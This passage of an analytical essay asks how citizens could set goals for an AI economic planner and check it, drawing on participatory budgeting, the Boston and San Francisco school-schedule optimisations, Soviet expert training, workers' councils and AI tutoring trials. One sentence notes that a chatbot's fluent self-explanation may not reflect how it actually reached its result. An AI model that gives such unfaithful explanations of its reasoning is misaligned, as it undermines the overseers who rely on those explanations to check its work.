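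Voters can also report how strongly they feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. This can break many deadlocks, though voters may exaggerate. It doesn't help the three groups above, because their positions are symmetrical and any fair count ends in a tie. The groups could take turns, adopting A, B and C in successive years. Each programme would then receive 100 units over three years, as it would under an even split, but would have no money for one of those years. Guaranteeing each programme at least 25 units would be more practical. The groups could still keep outvoting one another over the remaining 25 units, but no programme could lose all its funding.

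Another solution is to give voters spending power instead of a vote on the whole budget. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how a committee of 38 residents in the Swiss city of Winterthur did this with a cultural foundation's money. The residents first agreed on eight goals. Each then divided 15 points among the goals, which gave weights from 19% for curiosity and learning down to 6% for tradition and history. They also voted on how to split the money between these shared goals and personal taste. Individual members wanted anywhere from 20% to 80% to follow the shared goals, and the committee settled on half.

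Residents shared half of the 380,000-franc budget equally, so each had 5,000 francs of virtual money to spend on projects they personally liked. The other half went to the eight goals in proportion to their weights, and small groups judged how well projects served each goal. A program funded a project only if its supporters had enough virtual money left to pay for it, and charged them in proportion to their support. People who had already paid for several projects had less to spend on the next, so a majority couldn't take the whole budget. The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals. Everyone received a receipt showing where their money had gone and could move sliders to see how a different split would have changed the outcome.

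In Winterthur, a weight of 6% still gave tradition and history about 11,400 francs of spending power, whereas in a linear programme a goal with a slightly lower weight than the others can end up with nothing. The method suits grants well because applicants such as a puppet theatre and a choir don't need anything from each other. It would be harder to use for production, where a railway is useless without steel, power and trained drivers, and half a railway may be worth nothing.

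The committee separated taste from judgment because the previous year's members had been unsure whether to vote for what they enjoyed or what was good for the city. The distinction can matter in public services too. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) examines a system that San Francisco introduced in 2011 to match children to schools partly by their families' preferences. The city wanted diverse classrooms, but families' preferences differed by race and income, and by 2018 the school board had voted to redesign the system. A planner that adds up what each household wants for itself may defeat a goal that the same households would vote for.

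### Proposals for a whole economy

In *The Political Economy of Participatory Economics* (1991), the activist and writer Michael Albert and the economist Robin Hahnel propose a system that needs no vote on the plan's objective. Workers belong to councils at their workplaces, and consumers to councils in their neighbourhoods. A board announces a provisional price for every good, resource and type of labour. Consumer councils then propose what they want to use, and workers' councils propose what they will make and which inputs they need.

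If neighbourhoods ask for more bicycles than workshops offer to make, the board raises the price, as Lange's board would have done, and all the councils submit revised proposals. The rounds continue until supply covers demand for everything. Councils also approve or reject one another's proposals. A workshop's proposal passes if its output is worth at least as much as its inputs at the board's prices, and a neighbourhood's passes if its members' incomes cover its requests. Incomes depend mainly on effort, which colleagues judge.

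Lange's planning board gave instructions to managers, whereas these councils write the proposals themselves. The design also avoids many voting cycles, because people can choose bicycles over coats without a majority vote. Larger federations of councils would still have to make collective decisions about hospitals and railways, and the three groups' votes could cycle there as before.

The philosopher David Schweickart objected that people can't sensibly list a year's consumption in advance. Defenders answer that households could use broad categories, start from last year's figures and change their orders during the year. That answer seems adequate for goods like flour and socks but weaker for new products. The revisions would also take a lot of time from people who may have little interest in planning.

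Cockshott and Cottrell wanted to spare most citizens that work. In *Towards a New Socialism*, teams of economists draw up alternative plans, and a planning jury chosen by lot picks one. The whole population votes directly only on a few major matters, such as the level of tax and the shares of national income that go to investment, health and education. How well people chosen by lot make such decisions is an empirical question, but even an excellent jury could choose only among the plans the economists drew up. It would have much more control if it could reject them all and ask for one with, say, no cuts to rural clinics. The popular vote has another problem. When people vote on how to divide income among three or more uses, a majority may prefer one division to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

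Aaron Benanav, a social scientist at Cornell University, objects to reducing a society's aims to one number. In his model, as he summarises it in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, people receive credits for their own consumption, while firms pay one another in points. Firms can't turn leftover points into personal income or keep them to finance growth. A firm that wants to make a large investment applies to its industry's investment board, where elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society sit alongside technical experts. The board compares proposals on several criteria, such as ecological damage, the quality of work and free time, and doesn't ask for a financial return.

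An open statistical system, the Data Matrix, would forecast the effects of each proposal. It would have no power to decide, and citizens could petition to change or add indicators. For projects that cut across industries, such as a shift to clean energy, citizens' assemblies would help choose a broad approach, and committees with renewable five-year mandates would coordinate the funding.

In a weighted sum, a gain in output can cancel out a loss of clean air without anyone noticing. Keeping the goals separate prevents this, but someone still has to make the trade-off. A board that funds the insulation of old flats instead of a new hospital wing has judged how much one counts against the other, just as the town did when it chose among its plans. The advantage is that board members compare two actual projects and have to defend their choice. But they also gain considerable discretion. A published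 weight would at least let an applicant show that the board had treated two similar projects differently.

### Goals that change along the way

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, doubts that such procedures can govern AI. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that people form their values partly by using a technology, so they have no fixed standpoint from which to judge it. Nobody voted to make chatting with bots part of everyday life. Product teams and millions of users are already working out what AI means for authorship, teaching and intimacy, and by the time an assembly meets, AI will have changed its members.

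Morozov imagines an investment board that requires AI systems to be fair, private, energy-efficient and good for well-being. The systems might meet every criterion and still feel to their users like something other people had designed without consulting them. He would prefer many experiments run by cities, cooperatives and social movements, with enough money to try different ways of living with AI and to abandon the ones that disappoint.

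Benanav replies that AI is not special in changing what people value. Having a child or moving to another country does too, and people still have to choose. He says his boards would choose between rival projects, each combining several values in its own way, rather than settle a list of values and then apply it. People would learn what they cared about partly from the results.

Benanav also objects that Morozov never explains who would decide how to use scarce resources. A school can try existing AI tools within its ordinary budget, but a custom system for a whole district might cost 20 to 30 million of the 100 million points the education sector has to invest that year, and other schools would then go without something.

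In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov replies that he had acknowledged all along that values evolve in Benanav's model. He objects that most people would receive those values ready-made from distant committees, and that values lose meaning as more steps separate making them from living by them. He also suspects that efficiency would remain the overriding goal, because firms on strict budgets would pursue even care and sustainability efficiently.

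Benanav has the better argument about money. Experiments at the scale Morozov wants would compete for the same engineers and electricity, so somebody has to choose among them. But Morozov's point about changing values is a problem for anyone overseeing an AI planner. If a planner has shaped housing, work and schooling for ten years, people may vote to keep it because they have adapted to what it provides. Their approval is then weak evidence that it served their original goals. Choosing between concrete projects doesn't solve this. Regular reviews help only if an alternative still exists for comparison, such as a few districts that kept their old way of running schools.

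### Two school districts, one planning problem

Boston and San Francisco have both used optimisation to decide when schools should open, but they set the goals in very different ways. School hours are a planning problem because each bus serves several schools. If every school opened at 8:30, a district would need many more buses. Staggering the hours saves money, but some children then start very early or finish late.

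Boston's 125 schools opened at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Doctors advise against early starts for teenagers, yet 73% of the city's secondary pupils began at or before 8:00, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Many young children didn't get out until after 4:00 p.m. According to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), the district held 17 public meetings over 18 months and surveyed thousands of parents and staff.

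A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then wrote an algorithm that could search an enormous number of possible schedules in about half an hour. Few people would oppose its goals, which were later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for small children, lower costs and a fairer distribution of good hours among racial groups.

The new schedule did very well by those measures. The share of secondary pupils who started after 8:00 would rise from 27% to more than 94%, and the share of elementary pupils who left after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, that about 54% of pupils in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the most desirable hour. Under the old schedule, white pupils were the most likely to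 start then, and only 39% did. The Boston School Committee approved the policy on 6 December 2017.

Families then saw the times for their own schools. The schedule would change the hours of 84% of schools, and some children who started at 9:30 would have to arrive by 7:15. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against it. On 22 December the district shelved the plan. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes the superintendent's admission that the plan had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

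Goodman blames the consultation, which reached about 10,000 people but didn't make clear how much individual schools' start times might change or let families try out the model. In the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*, many parents said they supported the change for high schools but didn't see why their own schools' start times had to move so far. They had agreed with a goal without knowing how it would affect them.

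Michelle Wu, then a city councillor, demanded that no school's start time move by more than an hour from one year to the next. To a planner, this demand is a limit, and the schedule exceeded it by moving 17 elementary schools by two hours or more. Goodman points out that the team could easily have run the program again with more emphasis on stability. The new schedule would have been more stable but less equal, and families could have debated that tradeoff before the vote instead of after it.

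Joichi Ito, an MIT professor whom Goodman quotes, thought people would have accepted the schedule if they had understood what the algorithm was for. His view seems too generous to the algorithm. Local civil rights groups, including the NAACP, opposed the plan even though it spread the best hours evenly, because parents in low-wage jobs would find it hardest to adjust to a school day that ended at 1:15. After-school care for two children could cost more than $700 a month. Explaining the algorithm would not have settled whether fairness should be measured by who got which hours, as the district had done, or by who could afford the change, as its critics did.

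Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried again in San Francisco, where the school district asked in December 2020 for help with start times at its 133 schools. Before the pandemic, the schools had opened at as many as 18 different times. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the researchers replaced their detailed model of bus routes with a rougher one so that the computer could produce a schedule in tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and built a tool in an ordinary online spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the limits they cared about, and the tool returned the best schedules that met them.

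The officials used limits and plan variants together. They could impose a rule, see how it affected the whole district and withdraw it if they didn't like the result. By April 2021 they had a schedule under which schools would open at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that teachers could train together, and the district would save nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian argue in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that the main benefit was to make officials and researchers less dependent on each other. Officials could test an idea without waiting for the researchers to run it.

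San Francisco's success is some evidence that people set goals better when they can see workable plans. The same researchers worked in both cities, so technical skill is unlikely to explain the different outcomes. But the cities differed in other ways. A 2019 California law required later starts for older pupils by the autumn of 2022, so San Francisco, unlike Boston, couldn't keep its old hours. The pandemic had also closed San Francisco's classrooms and disrupted families' routines before the new hours took effect. Delarue calls the reopening a chance to start with a clean slate.

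It's also doubtful how much the public took part in San Francisco. *Let's Have a Conversation* lists parents and head teachers among the people who used the tools, but the abstract of the original study mentions only policymakers, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) refers to district leaders. The district surveyed elementary school families and staff in the spring of 2022, months after the new hours had taken effect, according to SFUSD (2022). The two cases therefore don't show that residents with such a tool would agree on a schedule. Boston consulted thousands of people for 18 months and failed, while San Francisco finished in about four months, perhaps partly because a small group of officials did the work and fewer people had a say.

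The survey results are positive but modest. INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes in a survey of nearly 28,000 people. Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, a student project on satisfaction with the new hours, counts 6,304 responses, so the larger figure may include people who never answered. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, compared with 2.73 for those who got their second choice and 1.84 for those who got their third. African American families averaged 2.98. The dissatisfaction among parents who got their second choice suggests that a better process may not have won people over to a compromise.

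San Francisco has since taken on another planning problem of this kind, grouping its schools into zones under a policy the district approved in 2020 for use from the 2026–27 school year. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, describes work on the policy. It notes that planners usually ask people for their preferences before showing them any workable map, much as Boston did with its timetable, and proposes involving the people affected while the maps are still being drawn. If parents as well as officials can ask for new maps and see the results, the zones would test public goal-setting better than either timetable did.

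## Whether specialist knowledge can be spread to most citizens

If running an economy took only the skills everyone learns at school, citizens could oversee a planner without having to trust anybody. Lenin came close to saying that those skills were enough. He argued in *The State and Revolution*, written shortly before his Bolshevik party seized power in Russia in 1917, that the main task in the first phase of communism would be accounting and control. This meant keeping track of work and products and making sure that everyone did a proper share. He said capitalism had already reduced this task to supervising, recording and issuing receipts, which any literate person who knew the four rules of arithmetic could do. In his view, post offices, railways, factories and banks had trained millions of workers in such routines, so workers could replace the capitalists and bureaucrats overnight.

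Lenin made an exception, in brackets, for engineers, agronomists and other scientifically trained staff. He said that they were obeying the capitalists and would work even better for the armed workers. He thought that people who could count would be able to control these specialists, even if they couldn't design a power station themselves.

This is partly right. A clerk at a cotton mill can record that ten tonnes of cotton went in and nine tonnes of cloth came out, and can ask about the missing tonne. But the clerk needs an engineer to say whether losing a tonne is normal, and that engineer may have sold the missing cotton. The clerk also can't use arithmetic to decide whether the mill should be making cloth at all.

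### The Soviet attempt to train its own experts

Within six months of taking power, Lenin was relying much more heavily on his exception. He wrote in an April 1918 pamphlet that the transition to socialism would be impossible without expert guidance, and that the state would have to pay the best experts far more than ordinary workers. He called the high pay a step backward and hoped that better organisation could end it in about a year.

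In 1928 the Soviet state still depended on engineers who were not Communists. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, in *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939*, cites an official count of just 138 Communist engineers in industrial enterprises that year. Communists in responsible posts had an average of four or five years of schooling, and many directors were former workers who knew nothing about the industry they ran. Often the experts made the decisions while the directors signed the papers and attended the meetings, an arrangement comfortable for both.

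In one case, the secret police objected when a group of state electrical factories chose one foreign telephone system over another. The group's Communist chairman gave the complaint to his chief engineer, who strongly supported the chosen system, and the engineer wrote the reply. The story comes from a statement the engineer made under arrest, so it may not be accurate in every detail. But party leaders circulated the statement to delegates at their 1930 congress, which suggests they found it believable.

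In 1928 the Soviet state put a group of mining engineers on trial for sabotage, and Stalin argued that experts could get away with sabotage because the Communists nominally in charge didn't understand the work. His solution was to train Communists and workers as engineers. By the end of the first five-year plan, about 150,000 Communists and former workers were in higher education. The state also promoted 140,638 workers from the factory bench to responsible administrative and specialist jobs between 1928 and 1933, and most of them learned the work by doing it.

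Existing managers made slower progress. In 1934 the party ordered all industrial managers to pass an examination in the "technical minimum", and 2,386 in heavy industry passed it the following year. Fitzpatrick mentions a factory workshop head whose formal education had ended in primary school 34 years earlier. After the course, managers like him could follow technical discussions at the plant, but they still knew far less than a technician.

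Most of those who finished a degree went on to leading or specialist posts. A government survey in January 1941 found that 89% of people who graduated between 1928 and 1932 held such posts, as did 72% of the graduates of 1933 to 1937, who included most of the workers and Communists that the campaign had sent to college. Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the country, belonged to this generation. In 1979, people who had entered higher education as adults during the first five-year plan still made up half the full members of the Politburo, the party's top body. They rose so fast partly because Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938 removed the people above them.

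Feldman (2020), in *Cadres Promotions in 1917–1941*, takes a darker view than Fitzpatrick. Soviet historians often pointed out that the first five-year plans had brought 800,000 to 900,000 people, most of them workers, into leading positions. Feldman stresses how many of them dropped out, and concludes that the state sacrificed a significant part of its promoted managers to industrialisation. The two accounts are compatible because Fitzpatrick's percentages leave out anyone who failed before graduating.

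The campaign is good evidence that a state can turn many factory workers into competent engineers within a decade, but it did much less for public oversight. The 150,000 students were about one in a thousand of the population, and after graduating they joined the people in charge. *Makhaevism After Machajski*, a chapter on fears that the educated would become a new ruling class, recounts that Nikolai Bukharin, a party leader, warned of this danger in the 1920s and traced it to the workers' low level of education. Sending the most ambitious workers to college didn't remove the danger, because everyone else still depended on experts, who were now also the rulers. By 1939 Stalin was telling workers to respect the educated.

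### Why outsiders struggle to check an expert

The directors who signed whatever their engineers gave them were in what the philosopher John Hardwig called epistemic dependence. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin, in *Economic Expertise in Postcapitalist Democratic Economic Planning* (2025), argue that a democratically planned economy would have the same problem with its economists. They expect the problem to persist even if the public sets the goals, experts only give advice, and economics loses its present bias towards capitalism.

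Their argument starts from the choices left open when the public votes for a goal such as sustainability. Somebody still has to decide what to measure and how much of it is enough. No analysis can include everything, so an economist has to choose what to include. The economist also has to choose how to measure it, because clean air, concrete and workers' mental health have no natural common unit. The main example is efficiency. Economists commonly call a firm efficient if it keeps its input costs low, but they include only the inputs the firm pays for. They count wages but leave out the housework that keeps employees fit for work.

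Suppose planners are deciding whether a hospital should keep 1,000 patients for five days after an operation or send them home after two. Each day on the ward takes one unit of paid work per patient, so early discharge saves the hospital 3,000 units. But relatives then have to care for the patients for the other three days, which takes one and a half units of work per patient each day, or 4,500 in all. If the planners ignore the relatives' work, they will recommend early discharge. If they count a unit of it as half a unit of paid work, early discharge still saves 750 units. If they count the two equally, early discharge takes 1,500 more units of work than the longer stay. The recommendation changes once a unit of relatives' work counts for more than two thirds of a unit of paid work, and somebody who reads only the recommendation won't know that it depends on this weighting.

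A full plan would contain a vast number of such values, many of them buried in computer code, and several small adjustments could add up to a large one. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin argue that publishing every choice wouldn't help much, because few people could work out their combined effect. To detect subtle bias, citizens would need roughly as much time and teaching as it takes to become an economist.

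They also doubt that citizens could rely on economists to expose one another. The economist who wins a debate may simply be better at hiding weak points, and if the whole profession has the same habit, nobody will raise it. Transparency rules have a similar limit, because anyone determined to mislead can find a way to do it within the rules. Overseers would have to search for weak points that the economist already knows about, and checking everything would use up the time that consulting experts was supposed to save.

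Russell and Tremblay-Pepin conclude that societies can manage this danger but never eliminate it. They want the public to treat economists as people who argue from a particular position, and to distrust anyone who claims to speak for neutral economics.

### Whether everyone has to see the bias

The argument is persuasive if every citizen has to become an expert. In a country of 50 million adults, giving each of them five years of economics would take 250 million years of study. But a thousand reviewers would need only 5,000 years, and the Soviet Union trained far more than a thousand people in a decade. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin also base their estimate of the effort required on judgment rather than measurements, though it seems about right for finding a misleading number deep inside a model.

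Bias isn't equally hard for everyone to see, either. A woman who took a week off work to nurse her father can ask whether the plan counted her week without knowing any economics, if somebody shows her what the plan includes. She would find it much harder to tell how a value of one half for her time combines with hundreds of other values. Their argument is therefore stronger for decisions about how to count something than about what to count.

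People with different interests will look for bias in different places. Suppose ten groups, such as carers, farmers and builders, each employ a reviewer who has a one in five chance of noticing a particular bias. If their chances are independent, at least one reviewer will notice it 89% of the time. But if all ten learned from the same textbooks and tend to miss the same biases, they may be hardly more likely to notice it than one reviewer alone. Reviewers therefore need different training as well as different employers.

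Experts can miss a bias in their own work, too. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026), a theoretical paper about software companies, gives the example of an insurer's pricing system. A data engineer adds what seems a routine step, turning addresses into risk scores, and doesn't notice that the scores reflect who lives in each neighbourhood. The engineer knows what the code does, and other people know what it would mean for customers, but nobody knows both. Gogoll argues that neither ethics training nor a review board can solve this alone. Engineers may not recognise that a technical detail matters morally, and if they do, colleagues may discount the warning because ethics isn't the engineer's job. An outsider who knows the neighbourhoods could therefore help even an honest expert notice the bias.

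Experts may still disagree about how to correct a bias after finding it. If the carers' reviewer values relatives' work at one and the planner's economist values it at one half, everyone else has to decide whom to believe. Some groups can also afford far more scrutiny than others. A construction industry can hire several economists, while people who nurse relatives at home may have no organisation. Public money for reviewers would reduce this inequality, though somebody would have to decide which groups qualify.

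### Four levels of knowledge

Knowledge of a plan can usefully be divided into four levels. Much of the disagreement about expertise comes from treating this knowledge as a single thing that people either have or lack.

| Level | What a person can do | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Using results | See what a plan would change and choose between plans | Understands that patients would go home three days earlier |
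| Asking good questions | Notice what might be missing and demand an answer | Asks whether anyone counted the relatives' work |
| Judging experts | Decide which of two experts deserves more trust | Compares two economists who value that work differently |
| Building the model | Make the calculation or take it apart | Finds the value in the code and works out its effect |

Russell and Tremblay-Pepin's estimate of the cost applies to building the model, but Lenin's four rules of arithmetic might be enough for using its results if somebody presents them well.

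It is less clear whether most citizens can learn to judge experts. A citizen can ask whether an economist's earlier forecasts came true, who pays for the research, and whether the economist answers direct questions plainly. These checks don't require the citizen to rebuild the economist's model, but a confident speaker with a poor argument could still pass them. A record of forecasts helps only when experts disagree about something that people can later observe, such as how many patients return to hospital within a month. Observation can't show what an hour of a daughter's time is worth, but the public can decide that for itself once somebody points out that there is a decision to make.

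A democracy needs fewer people at each higher level of expertise. Nearly everyone who votes on a plan should be able to use its results. Each affected group needs many members who can ask questions, because a single representative may miss something or change sides. Far fewer people need to be able to build models, as long as they don't all work for the planner.

### Workers with the power to decide

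From 1950, Yugoslavia gave employees formal power over their companies through elected workers' councils, without first giving them expertise. The sociologist Obradović (1972) studied who took part in the councils' decisions. After a six-month pilot in four companies, observers attended every council meeting at twenty companies in Bosnia, Croatia, Macedonia and Serbia for three years. They recorded how often and how long people spoke, how often they explained something, how many original proposals they made, and how many of those were accepted.

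Obradović first analysed discussions of markets, cooperation with other companies, internal economic problems and wages, and found that people with more education dominated all four. Managers and staff from the central expert departments were the most active, and members of the ruling League of Communists were also prominent. People who weren't on the council made more proposals than its elected members, and had more of them accepted. When he later pooled all fifteen subjects that came up at the meetings, he found the same pattern and described the structure of participation as authoritarian (Obradović, 1974, *Participation*).

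The study is unusually thorough and gives strong evidence that a legal right to decide doesn't make people equal in a meeting, but weaker evidence that lack of knowledge was the cause. Education, rank and party membership tended to go together, so a worker might have stayed quiet because he didn't understand the accounts or because his manager was sitting opposite. Obradović proposed a model of causes but left testing it to a later study. The result for wages makes ignorance a doubtful explanation, since workers know what they earn and care a great deal about it. The share of talk is also an imperfect measure of power, because a council that says little can still vote against a proposal.

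A textile mill in Tanzania provides a little evidence that training can help. In the early 1970s the government was setting up workers' councils in state companies, and its guidelines, *Workers' Education for Members of Workers' Councils and Management Executive Committees*, called for everyone involved to be trained. In *Workers' Participation in TANESCO and Friendship Textile Mill*, Maseko studied two council meetings at the mill, Friendship, which was the country's largest factory and had about 3,200 workers, most with no more than seven years of schooling.

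At the first meeting, the workers' representatives talked at length about pay and benefits but contributed very little on planning, production, marketing or the balance sheet. Most later said in interviews that they didn't understand even the basics of a balance sheet. They took a seven-day course before the second meeting, where they suggested new markets for the mill's cloth, cheaper suppliers of tools and machines, and better inspection and incentives in the weaving department, where workers were missing their targets. The council adopted these ideas. Some representatives still weren't sure what their role was.

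With only one mill, two meetings and no comparison group, nobody can say how much of the change came from the course. The representatives had also gained some experience, and the general manager, a former senior trade unionist, seems to have put them at ease. Still, the kind of improvement suggests that a week, though too short to learn accountancy, may have taught the representatives enough to see where their own knowledge of looms and suppliers was relevant. AI tutors might make such courses cheaper, and choosing panels by lot could allow longer courses for fewer people.

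The mill's canteen shows how much difference a simple question can make. At its first meeting, the council agreed to close the canteen and pay production workers a monthly allowance instead, because managers claimed that long meal breaks were lowering output. The board of directors asked the council to find out whether closing the canteen would raise production. The mill later reopened it. The council could have asked for that evidence without any specialist training, but it hadn't. Better questions alone would not have given the workers final authority, however, since the board also refused, for the time being, a wage increase that the council had approved.

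### Sharing out the expert work

Some advocates of democratic planning would rely more on changing people's jobs than on sending them on courses. In *Democracy and Economic Planning* (1988), the economist Pat Devine proposed that everyone move between different types of work over a lifetime, perhaps spending some years on a production line, some caring for others and some in planning or administration. He thought this, together with long-term education and regular practice in questioning experts, would enable people to judge the options experts offer even in fields they had never worked in.

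Albert and Hahnel would instead mix the tasks within each job, in an economy where neighbourhood and workplace councils draw up the plan by trading proposals. Each of what they call balanced jobs would contain a similar share of pleasant tasks and of tasks that build knowledge and confidence. In a hospital, an accountant might spend part of the week cleaning wards, while a cleaner helped to prepare the budget. Experts would also learn more about other people's work, which should make them easier to talk to.

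Neither scheme could give most citizens real experience of building a planning model. If a country has 30 million workers and needs 10,000 people at a time to build and maintain its models, that comes to 400,000 years of work over a 40-year career. An equal turn for everyone would last about five days, less than the course in Tanzania. Balanced jobs would make little difference. If the modellers spent half of each week on other work, the country would need 20,000 of them, which is still only one worker in 1,500. It would also have to train twice as many specialists for the same amount of specialist work, which is affordable for a small profession but would be expensive for surgeons.

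The schemes make more sense as a way to teach people to ask good questions. Somebody who has helped to draw up a hospital budget knows that next year's figures are partly guesswork, and may suspect the same of a railway budget. Regular rotation would also have avoided one result of the Soviet campaign, in which promoted workers left manual work and mostly stayed in the elite. A planner who expects to return to a production line in three years has a reason to care how the plan affects production lines. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin accept that broader experience would reduce the danger from experts, but not that it would remove it. Nobody has tried either scheme across a whole economy.

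### What adults can do now

By Lenin's standard, people in rich countries are well prepared. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports test results for people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions. On average across participating OECD members, about 91% reached at least Level 1 in numeracy, enough to solve one- or two-step problems with whole numbers, decimals and percentages. Overseeing a plan would require more skill, and the share of people who succeed falls quickly as the tasks get harder.

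| Numeracy level | Share who reach it or a higher one | What people at this level can do |
|---|---:|---|
| Level 2 | 75% | Read a stacked bar chart and evaluate a simple claim |
| Level 3 | 44.5% | Combine several sources of data and meet several conditions at once |
| Level 4 | 14% | Solve multi-step problems in unfamiliar settings |
| Level 5 | 1.7% | Judge whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim |

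The OECD also tested how well people solve problems that change as they work on them. About 32% could handle problems with several constraints or several goals at once, and even a very simple economic plan involves problems of this kind. The averages combine countries with very different results. In Finland, 31% of adults reached the top two levels in numeracy, compared with 2% in Chile.

These results make it unrealistic to expect most voters to check a planner's statistics, but they are less discouraging about the other levels of knowledge. Three quarters of adults can read the sort of chart that would show what a plan changes. The other quarter would struggle even with a well-made chart, so a planner that communicated only through charts would exclude them. The tests also measure what people can do alone with unfamiliar material, whereas the workers at the Tanzanian mill asked useful questions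 as a group, after a week of preparation, about a business they knew.

Planners also cannot count on skills to improve by themselves. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults had low skills, meaning that they scored at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy. Over about a decade, that share rose significantly in 11 of 27 countries and fell significantly only in Denmark and Finland. Ageing populations and immigration explain part of the rise. After adjusting for them, the OECD found that the share had fallen in seven countries, including Canada, England and Sweden.

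Figures on AI mostly show how familiar people are with it, not how well they understand it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, reports that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in December 2022. Another 48% had heard or read a little. Asked which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that about half of American adults have used a chatbot, up from a third in 2024. Using a chatbot teaches people little about a planner that balances labour against energy, where a tiny change in one weight can end food production. It may even mislead them, because a chatbot asked to explain itself can give a fluent answer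 whether or not that answer describes how it reached its result.

Better skills may also do little to make people feel they have a say. The OECD asked adults whether they believed they could influence politics. Among those with low skills, 16% strongly believed they could, compared with 18% of those with medium skills.

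## AI systems as teachers and advisers to citizens

Expertise is expensive mostly because it takes up an expert's time. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while the AI-assisted maths program it tested cost about $15. Tutoring 50 million adults would cost $150 billion a year at $3,000 each, compared with $750 million at $15 each.

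An AI system could help a citizen oversee a plan in three ways. It could teach her how planning works, so that she can judge later plans without help. It could answer her questions about a particular plan, such as why cement is being diverted from hospitals to a railway. Or it could turn her wishes into weights and limits that a planner can use. A poor lesson mainly wastes her time, but a wrong answer may change her vote, and a mistake in translating her wishes may change the plan without her noticing.

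### What the tutoring trials found

The most encouraging of three randomised trials reported in 2026 involved 1,763 students in 48 classes in Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini model in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, while teachers set the goals, wrote the opening prompts and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini mostly asked questions, and only 2% of its messages gave a direct solution.

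The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others on tests run by an outside firm, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the devices and the structured work in pairs.

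Students who started out stronger gained more. The estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation above average gained roughly 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started equally far below average gained only 0.06. If civic teaching worked the same way, it would do the least for the quarter of adults who would struggle with a simple chart.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the exercise website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software. Students in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more a year than those in the other grades, about what would be expected from earlier research on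 Khan Academy without AI.

Almost all the students tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Partway through the second year, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but the students didn't write to it any more often.

The third trial, which Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found harm. It involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in classes with access to the tutor than in classes on the same course without it. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian article about the study, puts the difference at about four points out of 100. Across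 all courses, the estimated drop was smaller and could more easily be due to chance. The losses appeared greater among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

This result is hard to interpret because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If they accounted for the whole four-point drop in the average, each would have had to lose about 28 points. The university's provost, who co-wrote the study, suggested in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the tutor may have led students to think AI was acceptable and to use other chatbots. That is plausible, though with only 30 instructors, differences in teaching and marking may also have contributed. According to Playtech, 74% of requests to the tutor sought direct answers, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's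 own work.

The weak results seem to have more to do with how people use a tutor than with how well AI can teach. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. In a trial with 7,200 students, students learned more when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

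Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when they used it to complete their work, though neither use helped consistently. The review also found that students can think they are learning more with AI when they aren't. That may be worse for oversight than learning nothing, because a citizen who wrongly believes she understands a plan has little reason to ask anyone else about it.

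### Why civic learning differs from school

An AI tutor can correct a student's maths because the problems have right answers. How much a shorter train journey should count against a shorter wait for surgery is a value judgement, so a tutor that marked her opinion wrong would be promoting a political view. It could still teach her what a shadow price is, or why three limits that each have public support may be impossible to meet together.

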